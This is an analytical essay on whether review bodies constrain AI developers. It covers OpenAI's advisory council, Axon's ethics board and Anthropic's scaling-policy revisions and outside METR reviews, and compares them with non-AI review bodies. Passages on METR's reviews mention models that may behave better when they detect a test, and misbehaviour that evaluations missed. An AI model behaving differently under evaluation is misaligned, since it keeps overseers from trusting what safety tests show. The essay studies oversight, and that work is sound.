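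OpenAI might have dropped adult mode even if the council had approved it, since it was dropping other side projects. In the same week it announced the end of Sora, its video app, as AFP reported in *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). But Sora used a great deal of computing power for the revenue it earned, whereas adult mode would have started with text only and probably cost much less to run. Saving resources therefore explains the end of Sora better than the end of adult mode.

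The main cause was most likely investors' fear for the company's reputation while the age checks were still unreliable. Publicity probably added to the pressure, since the council's warning reached the newspapers in the same month that OpenAI gave up. If so, the council had more influence through the press than in its January meeting. But this is a guess from the order of events, and the published accounts attribute the investors' doubts to Grok and the small upside, not to the council.

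### Announcing before asking

Both chief executives announced their plans before consulting their appointed advisers. Smith said his announcement was meant to "initiate a conversation", AP (2022) reported. A chief executive can reasonably float an idea in public, but Axon had a rule that it should discuss such plans with its board first.

OpenAI had less excuse for announcing adult mode first. It had held its first session with the council the week before Altman's post, and had earlier asked individual members which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI says their answers shaped the wording of those messages, so it knew how to consult these experts during a product's development. No public account suggests that it asked them about adult mode before Altman promised it.

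OpenAI reportedly told its advisers that it would go ahead with adult mode despite their concerns. Together with its earlier public promise, this is strong evidence that the company had already decided. A launch date alone would be weaker evidence because it can be provisional, as it was when OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1. The evidence for adult mode is also stronger than anything known about the GPT-4o launch, where OpenAI at least described a result that would have changed its plan.

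Yet OpenAI did not launch the feature. A cancelled product is weak evidence that a review works unless the reviewers' objection helped to cancel it. Investors, journalists or courts may change a decision that the reviewers could not. The reviewers' objection very probably helped at Axon, although it took resignations, but it is much less certain that it did at OpenAI.

Both boards' reviews were genuine. The members judged the proposals on their merits and said no, and OpenAI had said openly that the decision was its own. Management was at fault for how it treated their advice.

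### Four design choices

In their study of how to design an AI ethics board, Schuett and colleagues discuss several choices that bear on these cases.

| Choice | What Schuett and colleagues suggest | Axon's board | OpenAI's council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding votes | Probably more effective, but many companies would resist | None | None |
| Appointment | A separate committee picks the first members, who then pick their successors | Axon's directors picked the first members | OpenAI picked the members |
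| Publication | A board without binding votes can put pressure on the company by going public | Annual reports, then a public resignation | A newspaper report, about two months after the objection |
| Pay | Indirect funding protects independence | $5,000 a year, $5,000 per meeting, and travel | Not mentioned in OpenAI's announcement |

A binding vote would have ended adult mode in January without any help from investors. At Axon, one would have stopped the police trial but perhaps not the school drones, because Smith never brought them to the board. Microsoft likewise tested GPT-4 in India without asking a board whose approval it needed. A binding vote is only useful if the company must bring every relevant project to the board and someone outside management can enforce that requirement.

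Both companies chose their own advisers, who still voted against them, by two to one at Axon and unanimously at OpenAI. Management's control over appointments is therefore a weak sign of a rigged review when the members have reputations and jobs elsewhere. Schuett and colleagues consider the first appointments particularly important because poor choices can threaten a board's survival. They also warn that a company that controls later appointments can gradually change a board's direction. OpenAI's council has already changed. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* named Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski among the original eight, but a later version of OpenAI's page lists six members and omits both. OpenAI's page gives no reason for their absence, which may have nothing to do with adult mode.

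Publication seems to have made the biggest difference. Axon's board was used to publishing reports and had begun one on the drones when Smith made his announcement, so its members could explain themselves to the public within days. The OpenAI council's objection stayed private from January to March. During that time, people knew that OpenAI had wellbeing advisers and was planning adult mode, but not that the advisers opposed it. However, a company may show less to advisers who have a right to publish. A fixed delay, or a right to publish only the conclusion, would reduce that problem.

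Low pay may also have made it easier for Axon's board members to resign. With two official meetings a year, a member earned about $15,000 plus travel, which most people with another job can afford to give up. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure sums and would lose far more by resigning. But a board that meets twice a year could not examine every new model from a large AI developer. A company that wanted such reviews would have to pay for much more of its advisers' time. With more pay at stake, the advisers would need the rule that Schuett and colleagues recommend, which bars the company from removing members for their decisions.

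## Anthropic: executives decide, the board and the trust are told, and the rules can change

The outside advisers at Axon and OpenAI could only give opinions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a more powerful outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. But in ordinary cases the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model, and then tell the board and the trust.

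### Who can stop a release

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Every three to six months, the company's experts draft a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and ask colleagues to look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. After they approve the report, they send it to the board and the trust with their decision and the internal criticism.

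Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, the same two executives decided, but they had to tell the board and the trust their decision before going ahead. The current sequence gives the directors less chance to object. Risk Reports also no longer coincide with releases, so directors may receive the full analysis of a model after customers have started using it. Two other rules partly make up for this by requiring Anthropic to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model and to brief the trust regularly.

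The board and the trust each have a veto in one situation. Executives may want to go ahead with a risky model, arguing that it adds little danger because rivals' models already pose similar ones. If this argument plays "a major role" in the decision, both bodies must explicitly approve the Risk Report. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is an executive, interprets the policy and so decides first whether the argument was important enough to trigger the veto.

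| Body | What it can do | What it cannot do under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve Risk Reports and releases, and propose changes to the rules | Change the rules alone, or rely mainly on rivals' risks without approval |
| Board | Approve or reject rule changes, and veto a case based on rivals' risks | Vote on an ordinary release |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect directors, veto a case based on rivals' risks, approve the choice of outside reviewers and request extra reviews | Block an ordinary release, or a rule change, on which the board need only consult it |
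| Outside reviewers | Publish their disagreement | Delay a release |

The board also has the usual powers of a company board, including replacing the chief executive, so the trust's greatest power is its control of board seats. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, the trust had five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic planned for it to elect a majority of the board within four years. Trustees who distrusted the executives could eventually choose directors who would remove them. But they could hardly use this power against a particular launch, because changing a board takes much longer than releasing a model.

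The Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the rules, proposes changes to them and receives reports of breaches, roles that a court would separate. Anthropic has added some protection for dissent. Staff can report a breach anonymously and to a different executive, and a complaint about the officer must also reach a member of the board. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, so many people inside the company could challenge a misleading public version.

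### Opus 4 and the footnote

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It could not rule out that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon, though it had not established this. The safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests, and security measures to stop thieves from copying the model.

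Anthropic's own rules all but required the step, which the company called a precaution. Under version 2.2, a model could stay at the lower standard only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger threshold, and Anthropic's tests could no longer show that. The rule worked as intended, since an uncertain result was enough to add conditions to the release. It is less clear that anyone changed management's mind. Anthropic had published its plans for these safeguards in October 2024, so its engineers had expected to need them for some model.

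Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the authority to make the decision. Anthropic published its reasons with a system card, and no reviewer is known to have objected. The first outside review of a risk report on Opus 4 came five months later and covered sabotage by the model, not weapons.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had changed what ASL-3 required. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats that the security standard had to withstand. According to the revision log on Anthropic's website, the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic calls this a "minor revision" in the log. It may be minor in the sense that few companies could stop a skilled employee from stealing a model, but it meant that the standard did not require protection against such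 employees when it first came into force.

### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Selected organisations could use it for defensive work, and Anthropic published a system card.

The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. In a revision that took effect on 2 April, Anthropic had clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought that appropriate. Executives used that freedom to hold the model back, and the policy gave the board and the trust no vote on the decision.

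Anthropic's leaders gave up sales over a danger that their own rules didn't cover, which is hard to explain if their safety process exists only to approve releases. It is less clear whether anyone could have made them do it. There is no public sign that a reviewer pressed for or opposed the decision. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-6.1, Anthropic isn't known to have abandoned a release date, so Mythos Preview may never have been meant for general release in that form.

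### Dropping the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did, and to pause if it could not build the required safeguards in time. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective on 24 February, ended that promise. It separated what the company planned to do by itself from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did not promise to follow the recommendations unless other developers did too.

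Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ greatly from its own plans at the most serious threshold, which concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that neither a government nor a malicious employee with the highest access could steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and test its models' behaviour systematically. These projects are useful, but Anthropic doesn't have to finish them to continue developing models.

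Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It kept a narrower promise to delay if it has built or is about to build a model past the research threshold and judges that it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.

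The rewrite also added Risk Reports. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that these reports allow Anthropic to signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high, even if it proceeds. Such a report would be more honest than one that declared every released model safe, but it would be strange to read because the company would be warning the public about a danger while adding to it.

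Critics think the collective action argument excuses the behaviour that the original policy was meant to prevent. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI that it calls dangerous, while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cite the February revision. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. Signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, but also Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded the rival company xAI.

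Anthropic did weaken its pledges, as the statement says, and comparing the two versions confirms it. But "quietly" is an unfair description of the February revision, which Anthropic (2026) announced in a post that gave its reasons. The word better describes the May 2025 footnote.

Amodei (2026) gave a broader defence on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to pause if safeguards were missing, whatever the chief executive believed.

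### An update or an escape

When a developer loosens its rules, outsiders can learn the most from how close a model was to the old limit, though who approved the change and how much notice the company gave are also informative. Three of Anthropic's revisions loosened a rule that was already causing difficulty or seemed about to.

| Revision | What became looser | What was happening at the time |
|---|---|---|
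| October 2024 | The interval between rounds of tests grew from three months to six | Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days late |
| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard excluded more insiders | Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model eight days later |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped the promise to pause whatever rivals did | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a research threshold |

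The 2024 change looks the most innocent. Anthropic disclosed that it had missed the deadline by three days, along with three other shortfalls, and argued that a longer interval would prevent rushed tests. A company trying to avoid the rule would be unlikely to publicize so short a delay.

The 2025 footnote looks the worst because it was so narrow and conveniently timed. The innocent explanation is that Anthropic never meant the standard to include such insiders and noticed the gap when it prepared to apply it. A dated draft or board paper from before the Opus 4 tests would support this.

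The rule change of February 2026 is harder to judge. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating entry-level research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required the company to argue in detail that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Fourteen days later, Anthropic replaced the whole system. Most likely, it saw a real chance that it could not keep its promise without falling behind, and changed the promise before that happened. That was more honest than breaking the promise, but the old policy was valuable because it might one day have forced Anthropic to stop when stopping was expensive, and the revision removed that possibility.

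The approval process provides little reassurance in any of these cases. The board must approve changes in consultation with the trust, but no director's or trustee's view of the February revision is public. The policy also allows Anthropic to publish a change on the day it takes effect, as it did in February. Publishing the trust's advice would help, as would a minimum notice period, especially if the old rules continued to apply to any model already in testing. Two months after the revision, Anthropic did strengthen the trust by letting it request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

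### What outside reviewers saw, and what they changed

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice exercise that assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It was published with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which drew on redacted and unredacted drafts.

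METR disagreed more sharply the following year. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But it doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because a model that can tell it is in a test may behave better than usual. It also noted minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Anthropic revised its report within three weeks of the first version, and METR reviewed both versions.

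In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report arguing that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the way the questions were framed, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, and expected Anthropic to correct the public report.

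These reviews changed what Anthropic wrote, but there is no evidence that they changed a release, and they could hardly have done so because Opus 4.6 was already in public use. METR said it would have been less confident in its March conclusion if the model had not already been available for weeks without a major incident. METR was therefore relying partly on a release that an earlier review might have delayed. The current policy keeps this order. Executives approve a Risk Report before outside reviewers receive it, and the reviewers receive it within a week of when the board and the trust do. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

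*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers part of the August 2026 report and is based only on the internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but a reviewer who knows that the company can suppress the whole text may choose milder words from the start. The August report also contains Claude's assessment of Anthropic's case that the risk from Claude is low. That assessment can't count as independent, however perceptive it is.

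For its next assessment METR had much better access, including a private version of the report and extensive other data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate worry, especially for a company that thinks AI is advancing too fast, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's judgement on trust.

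### Reaching the threshold

METR's November work concerned the threshold that would have mattered most under the old promise. Under the current policy, a model would cross this threshold if it replaced all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also cross it if it saw AI capabilities improve, or expected them to improve, twice as fast as they otherwise would, plausibly in large part because AI was doing the research.

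In August, Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, says that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. Because the call was close and the data were uncertain, the disagreement is weak evidence that Anthropic shaded its answer.

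Five days later Anthropic changed its answer. In an amended share prospectus filed on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's published review probably didn't cause the change, because Anthropic had already written in an earlier version of the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's private discussions with the company may have influenced it. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors who read the prospectus closely were among the first to know.

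Under the February rules, meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. The older policy also had a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, but it required the company to have safeguards in place before continuing. The definitions differ, so nobody can say that the old rule would have forced a pause on the same day. But Anthropic dropped that requirement less than nine months before it met a threshold of the same kind.

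Anthropic then slowed down anyway. On 30 November Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

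The delay counts against the view that Anthropic dropped its promise to race without limits. But the delay was voluntary, and executives could decide how long it would last. There is no public information on whether the board, the trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer pressed for it, so the delay can't show that any of them would have prevailed over a chief executive who wanted to continue.

The next Risk Report, due by about February 2027, will show how Anthropic interprets its remaining obligations. The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the research threshold. Anthropic says it has met the threshold as a company, but according to the 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, that model has not. Read literally, the policy could therefore let Anthropic announce that it had crossed its most serious threshold without having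 to commission an outside review. If Anthropic commissions one anyway, with reviewers the trust has approved and no right to veto their conclusions, that will be better evidence of good faith than the policy's wording.

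## Four review bodies outside AI, and what a run of approvals proves

Outsiders can see much of what executives at OpenAI and Anthropic decided, but very little of what reviewers contributed. Some review bodies outside AI have left a fuller record in court filings, sworn testimony and official statistics. This section uses four of them to test the signs of a predetermined review: a secret surveillance court, the military tribunals at Guantánamo Bay, the committees that decide whether a company should sue its own directors, and a US environmental review that a court threw out.

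### A court that almost never refuses

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether US agencies may wiretap or search people to gather foreign intelligence. The people under surveillance do not take part, and in most cases the judge hears only from the government. In 2013, press reports often cited the court's approval rate of more than 99%, as one would expect from a rubber stamp.

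The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton (2013), explained in two letters to the Senate why the rate was misleading. The government normally submits a draft at least a week before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft, calls the government with questions and writes the judge an analysis of the draft's weaknesses. The judge forms a preliminary view, which the staff pass on to the government. The government can then add facts, change its request, ask for a hearing or withdraw it. The 99% covers only final applications, so it leaves out requests that the government dropped after learning that the judge would refuse them.

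From July to September 2013 the court kept a different count, finding that 24.4% of matters involved substantive changes resulting from its own questions or actions, excluding corrections of typing errors. Walton believed these three months were typical but warned that deciding whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it could be a "judgment call". The court was also measuring its own influence while the press was questioning it.

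The law professor Stephen Vladeck called the data "practically useless" without a better idea of what the changes were, according to the technology magazine CIO. He had a point, because a judge who shortens a wiretap or asks for an extra report does much less than one who refuses the wiretap. Still, the figure is good evidence that somebody read the applications and got the government to change a fair number of them.

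The Department of Justice (2026) now reports both counts side by side. In 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance, modifying eight of them. The second count covers applications as first proposed, and it also includes those that sought only physical searches. Of these 257 applications, the court granted 157 as drafted, modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three outright. This count treats an application as refused if the government withdrew it after hearing that the court would not grant it. The share approved unchanged was therefore about 97% by the first count and about 61% by the second.

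Ordinary criminal wiretaps have an even higher approval rate. Walton noted that from 2008 to 2012, judges turned down five of 13,593 applications. Some of those judges may have been too trusting. But prosecutors who apply often learn what a judge will accept and stop asking for anything else, so even a strict judge may have little to refuse.

### Guantánamo's repeated hearings

In the summer of 2004 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal courts could hear challenges from detainees at Guantánamo Bay. The Defense Department responded by creating Combatant Status Review Tribunals, panels of three officers who decided whether each detainee was properly classified as an enemy combatant. On paper the tribunals were fairly well designed. McGarrah told the Senate that the officers swore to be impartial and decided by majority vote (*Testimony of Rear Admiral James M. McGarrah*, 2005). Another officer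 helped the detainee prepare, and the officer who presented the case had to search government files for evidence in the detainee's favour.

McGarrah, who ran the process, reported that the panels had heard 558 cases, confirmed 520 detainees as enemy combatants and found that 38 no longer met the criteria. By June 2007, the Department of Defense's *Combatant Status Review Tribunal Summary* showed 572 hearings and 534 confirmations, and the number who no longer met the criteria was still 38. Detainees had therefore won 6.6% of the hearings. That is twice the rate at which the boards in the Israeli minutes voted against their chief executives, so the tribunals would seem more independent than those boards if judged by approval rates alone.

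The best evidence against the tribunals came from one of their own members, Stephen Abraham, an Army Reserve intelligence officer and civilian lawyer who worked in McGarrah's office from September 2004 to March 2005. *Testimony of Stephen Abraham as Member of a CSRT* (Abraham, 2007), a sworn declaration, describes the one panel on which he sat. He and two Air Force officers found no factual basis for classifying the detainee as an enemy combatant. McGarrah and his deputy immediately questioned the finding and ordered the panel to reopen the hearing so that the presenting officer could argue the case again. The panel heard nothing of substance and kept its finding. Abraham was never assigned to another panel. He also recalled that in every meeting he attended with the office's leaders after a panel had found for a detainee, they wanted to know "what went wrong".

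The finding did not help the detainee, Abdullah al-Ghazawy, because a second panel reversed it two months later without his knowledge. Abraham (2007), in *Upholding the Principle of Habeas Corpus for Detainees*, told a House committee that he had learned of the reversal from the government's own filing in al-Ghazawy's court case, so the evidence for the second hearing doesn't depend on Abraham's word. The same panel, number 32, also reversed another panel's finding in favour of a detainee named Anwar Hassan. Abraham concluded that officials had convened Panel 32 specifically to overturn such findings. He had no part in assigning panels, but his inference is reasonable. In These Times' *Bush's Pentagon Defends Rigged Kangaroo Court Proceedings* quotes a New York Times report that Pentagon officials who disagreed with a result would order a second or even a third hearing until they approved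 of the finding.

In the Pentagon's defence, McGarrah had told the Senate openly that he could return a case to a panel for further deliberation, although he also called the tribunals a "one-time process". Appeal courts often send cases back, and new evidence is a good reason to do so. According to Crimmins (2007), al-Ghazawy's lawyer said the government claimed to have secret new evidence for the second hearing, but the lawyer contended that none existed. Citizendium's *Stephen Abraham* records that a Pentagon spokesman, Chito Peppler, responded to the declaration by praising the protection the procedures gave detainees.

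Abraham testified that the leaders did not examine findings against detainees in the same way, which the defence doesn't explain. If they had only wanted accurate results, they would have reopened some of those findings too, especially as they outnumbered findings in detainees' favour by more than ten to one.

An AI developer could do much the same, though outsiders could easily confuse it with the normal cycle of testing, fixing and retesting a model. The equivalent of Panel 32 would be a company taking the same model, with the same test results, to new reviewers because the first group had objected. An outsider would want to know what changed between the two reviews, and whether the company ever asks for a second opinion on an approval.

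### What the tribunals' totals left out

The official totals give one result for each detainee, so al-Ghazawy presumably appears only among the confirmed enemy combatants. The surveillance court's 99% figure also left out the first round, including changes the judges had demanded, which made them look more compliant than they were. The Guantánamo totals omit findings that officials overturned, which has the opposite effect of making the panels look more independent than they were.

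The department recorded 532 hearings in 2004, of which detainees won 29, and 26 in 2005, of which they won nine. The higher share of wins in 2005 fits Abraham's testimony that only a finding for the detainee slowed the process down, since such cases would have tended to finish last. The department may also have left its most doubtful cases until the end.

Most panels probably needed no pressure to confirm a classification, because three honest officers working under the same conditions would have confirmed nearly every one. When Abraham visited intelligence agencies to check for evidence in a detainee's favour, they showed him only material they had selected in advance, and refused to state in writing that they had held nothing back. Under the rules, panels had to presume that the government's evidence was "genuine and accurate". According to Abraham (2007), *Second Affidavit, November 9,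 2007*, leaders also wanted more than 500 hearings finished within 120 days if possible, and no witnesses other than detainees appeared at any hearing.

Outside attention had some effect. Worthington (2007), in *Guantánamo whistleblower launches new attack on rigged tribunals*, reported that many people credited Abraham's declaration with persuading the Supreme Court to take up the detainees' case. That October, the military was looking for new or overlooked evidence that might justify fresh hearings. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. reviewing enemy combatant hearings* (2007), the officer in charge at Guantánamo attributed this to "all the outside eyes looking in".

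After the Supreme Court ruled in the detainees' favour in June 2008, federal judges began to examine individual cases. Nesbitt (2010) counted 38 detainees who had won, which happens to be the number the tribunals had cleared. These rulings suggest that the tribunals confirmed many classifications on weak evidence, but they can't establish an error rate, because the results depended heavily on the legal standard. A report discussed in Lawfare found that detainees won more often than not until an appeals court ruled in Al-Adahi, and then lost eleven of the next twelve decisions.

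### Directors who investigate their colleagues

Shareholders can sue a company's directors on the company's behalf. The board may then appoint a special litigation committee of directors with no stake in the case to decide whether the company should pursue the claims, settle them or ask a court to dismiss them. The committee normally hires its own lawyers and investigates, but its members are judging people they work with. Delaware's Supreme Court wondered whether such members might think "there but for the grace of God go I". Directors who review a model that their company's executives want to release are in a similar position.

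For decades, nearly every legal scholar believed these committees always ask for dismissal. Myers, in *The Decisions of the Corporate Special Litigation Committees*, traced the belief to surveys of published court decisions from the 1980s. The largest covered 44 committee decisions and found only one in favour of pursuing a claim. Myers instead searched companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found 97 decisions from 1993 to 2006. The committees sought dismissal in 58, settled in 29 and pursued claims in ten.

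The older surveys probably went wrong because settlements are less likely than dismissals to appear in the law reports. If a committee asks for dismissal, the shareholder's lawyers are likely to fight it, and a judge has to write an opinion. When everyone agrees to settle, there is usually no opinion to publish. Of the 27 committee decisions in Myers's data that also appeared in published cases, 74% were for dismissal and 7% for settlement. Of the 70 that did not, 54% were for dismissal and 39% for settlement.

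A committee could settle for a token sum to look tough, so Myers also measured the recoveries. The median recovery was 0.75% of the company's value when the committee pursued the claims, 0.25% when it settled, and zero when it sought dismissal. That pattern fits committees that pursue strong claims and drop weak ones. Myers acknowledged that the companies that disclose the most may also have the most conscientious directors, which could have biased the results.

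A later and larger study, *An Empirical Study of Special Litigation Committees* by Krishnan, Davidoff Solomon and Thomas, was less favourable. It examined 384 cases from 1990 to 2015 and concluded that the committees were biased towards management. Of the reports that committees filed with courts, 73% recommended dismissal. Committees recommended settling or pursuing claims in only 12% of all cases, yet 40% of all cases settled, for a median of about $6 million. Many committees were apparently ready to drop claims that turned out to have value.

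The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A committee that settles may have little reason to file a report, so dismissals will make up a larger share of reports than of decisions. Neither study supports the old belief that committees always dismiss. They differ on whether the dismissals were deserved, which is hard to judge without knowing how strong each claim was.

Krishnan and colleagues tried to get round this by comparing states, and found that committees were more likely to recommend dismissal where judges scrutinised their work least. If the claims were equally strong everywhere, the committees must have been adjusting their advice to what a court would accept. The comparison is imperfect because defence lawyers seem to consider local rules when choosing where to use committees, and may use them for different kinds of claims in different states. Still, it is some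 of the best available evidence that an outside check changes what internal reviewers recommend.

The public record on AI boards is probably skewed in a similar way. Leaks, lawsuits and resignations follow disputes, so a safeguard that a board obtains quietly is as easy to miss as a settlement. The record can also favour the companies, because they choose which acts of restraint to announce.

### The whale contract

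In the United States, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of a project before they commit to it. *Metcalf v. Daley* concerned the Makah, a tribe in Washington state with a treaty right to hunt whales. They had stopped in the 1920s, when commercial whaling had almost wiped out the gray whale, and once the species recovered, they wanted to resume. They needed a quota from the International Whaling Commission and asked the US government's ocean agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), to help them get one.

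| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 1996 | NOAA signs an agreement to request a quota for the tribe |
| June 1996 | The US makes the request, then withdraws it for lack of votes |
| July 1997 | After a complaint from campaigners, NOAA says it will assess the environmental effects |
| 22 August 1997 | NOAA publishes a draft assessment |
| 13 October 1997 | NOAA and the tribe sign a second agreement |
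| 17 October 1997 | The final assessment finds no significant effect |
| 18 October 1997 | The commission's annual meeting opens, and later approves a quota |

In *Metcalf v. Daley*, a federal appeals court ruled by two to one that the assessment came too late. Under an established test, an agency must finish its assessment before it makes an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources". Trott (2000), writing for the majority, found that NOAA had made that commitment when it signed the first agreement. NOAA could have made its promise conditional on the result of the assessment. Because it didn't, an unfavourable result might have put it in breach of contract.

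The court did not require officials to be impartial, and it allowed an agency to name the option it prefers before the review ends. The judges contrasted NOAA's whaling agreement with an earlier case, in which the Forest Service had a tentative schedule it could still change. Most launch dates at AI companies are closer to the tentative schedule. A contract that requires a developer to deliver a model by a certain day, whatever the safety tests show, would be closer to the whaling agreement. The GPT-4o launch falls between the two, because no known contract fixed the date but executives reportedly refused to move it.

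The government argued that it had already produced an assessment, so the court had nothing left to order. Trott replied that the agreement had probably influenced the assessment, which included a warning that withdrawing support would "likely plunge the Tribe into a difficult controversy with the United States". The court ordered NOAA to suspend the agreement and redo the assessment. If the case returned to court, the government would have to prove that the new assessment was objective.

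Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, who dissented from Trott's opinion, pointed out that the majority had found no error in the assessment itself. NOAA still had to issue regulations before anyone could hunt, so in Kleinfeld's view it had not lost control of the outcome. He warned that if courts punished visible preferences, officials would hide them in "the land of winks and nods" and pick authors they could rely on to reach the conclusion they wanted.

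Kleinfeld was right about the first point, which limits what prior commitment can prove. The court showed that the procedure was unfair, but not that whaling would harm the gray whale. Similarly, an AI model released after a predetermined review may be safe. The warning about winks and nods also applies to AI companies, which will have a reason to keep their launch dates private if outsiders start comparing them with test dates.

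It is also hard to repair a predetermined review by ordering another one. In its new assessment, NOAA said its objective was to accommodate the tribe's whaling rights "to the fullest extent possible" without threatening the whale population. It had a good reason for this, since the treaty binds the government, and it did consider allowing no hunt. But the new review was still done by the agency that had done the first one, and it wanted the same result as before.

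### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a share p of the models brought to a board deserve refusal, and the board refuses each of those with probability s. In any one review, the chance of a refusal is ps, so the chance of an approval is 1 − ps. If the reviews are independent, the chance that the board approves all n models it reviews is (1 − ps)^n. A rubber-stamp board approves everything, so it is 1/(1 − ps)^n times as likely as the first board to produce a run of n approvals.

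The table assumes 20 reviews and a fairly good board that refuses 80% of the models it should.

| Share of models that deserve refusal | Chance that the fair board approves all 20 | How far the clean record favours "rubber stamp" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 33 to 1 |

Someone who starts out thinking the board is equally likely to be fair or a rubber stamp should, after 20 straight approvals, be 69% confident that it is a rubber stamp if 5% of models deserve refusal, and 97% confident if 20% do. Outsiders don't know the actual share. If they consider 5% and 20% equally plausible, the 20 approvals favour a rubber stamp by about 4 to 1, which is some evidence but far from proof.

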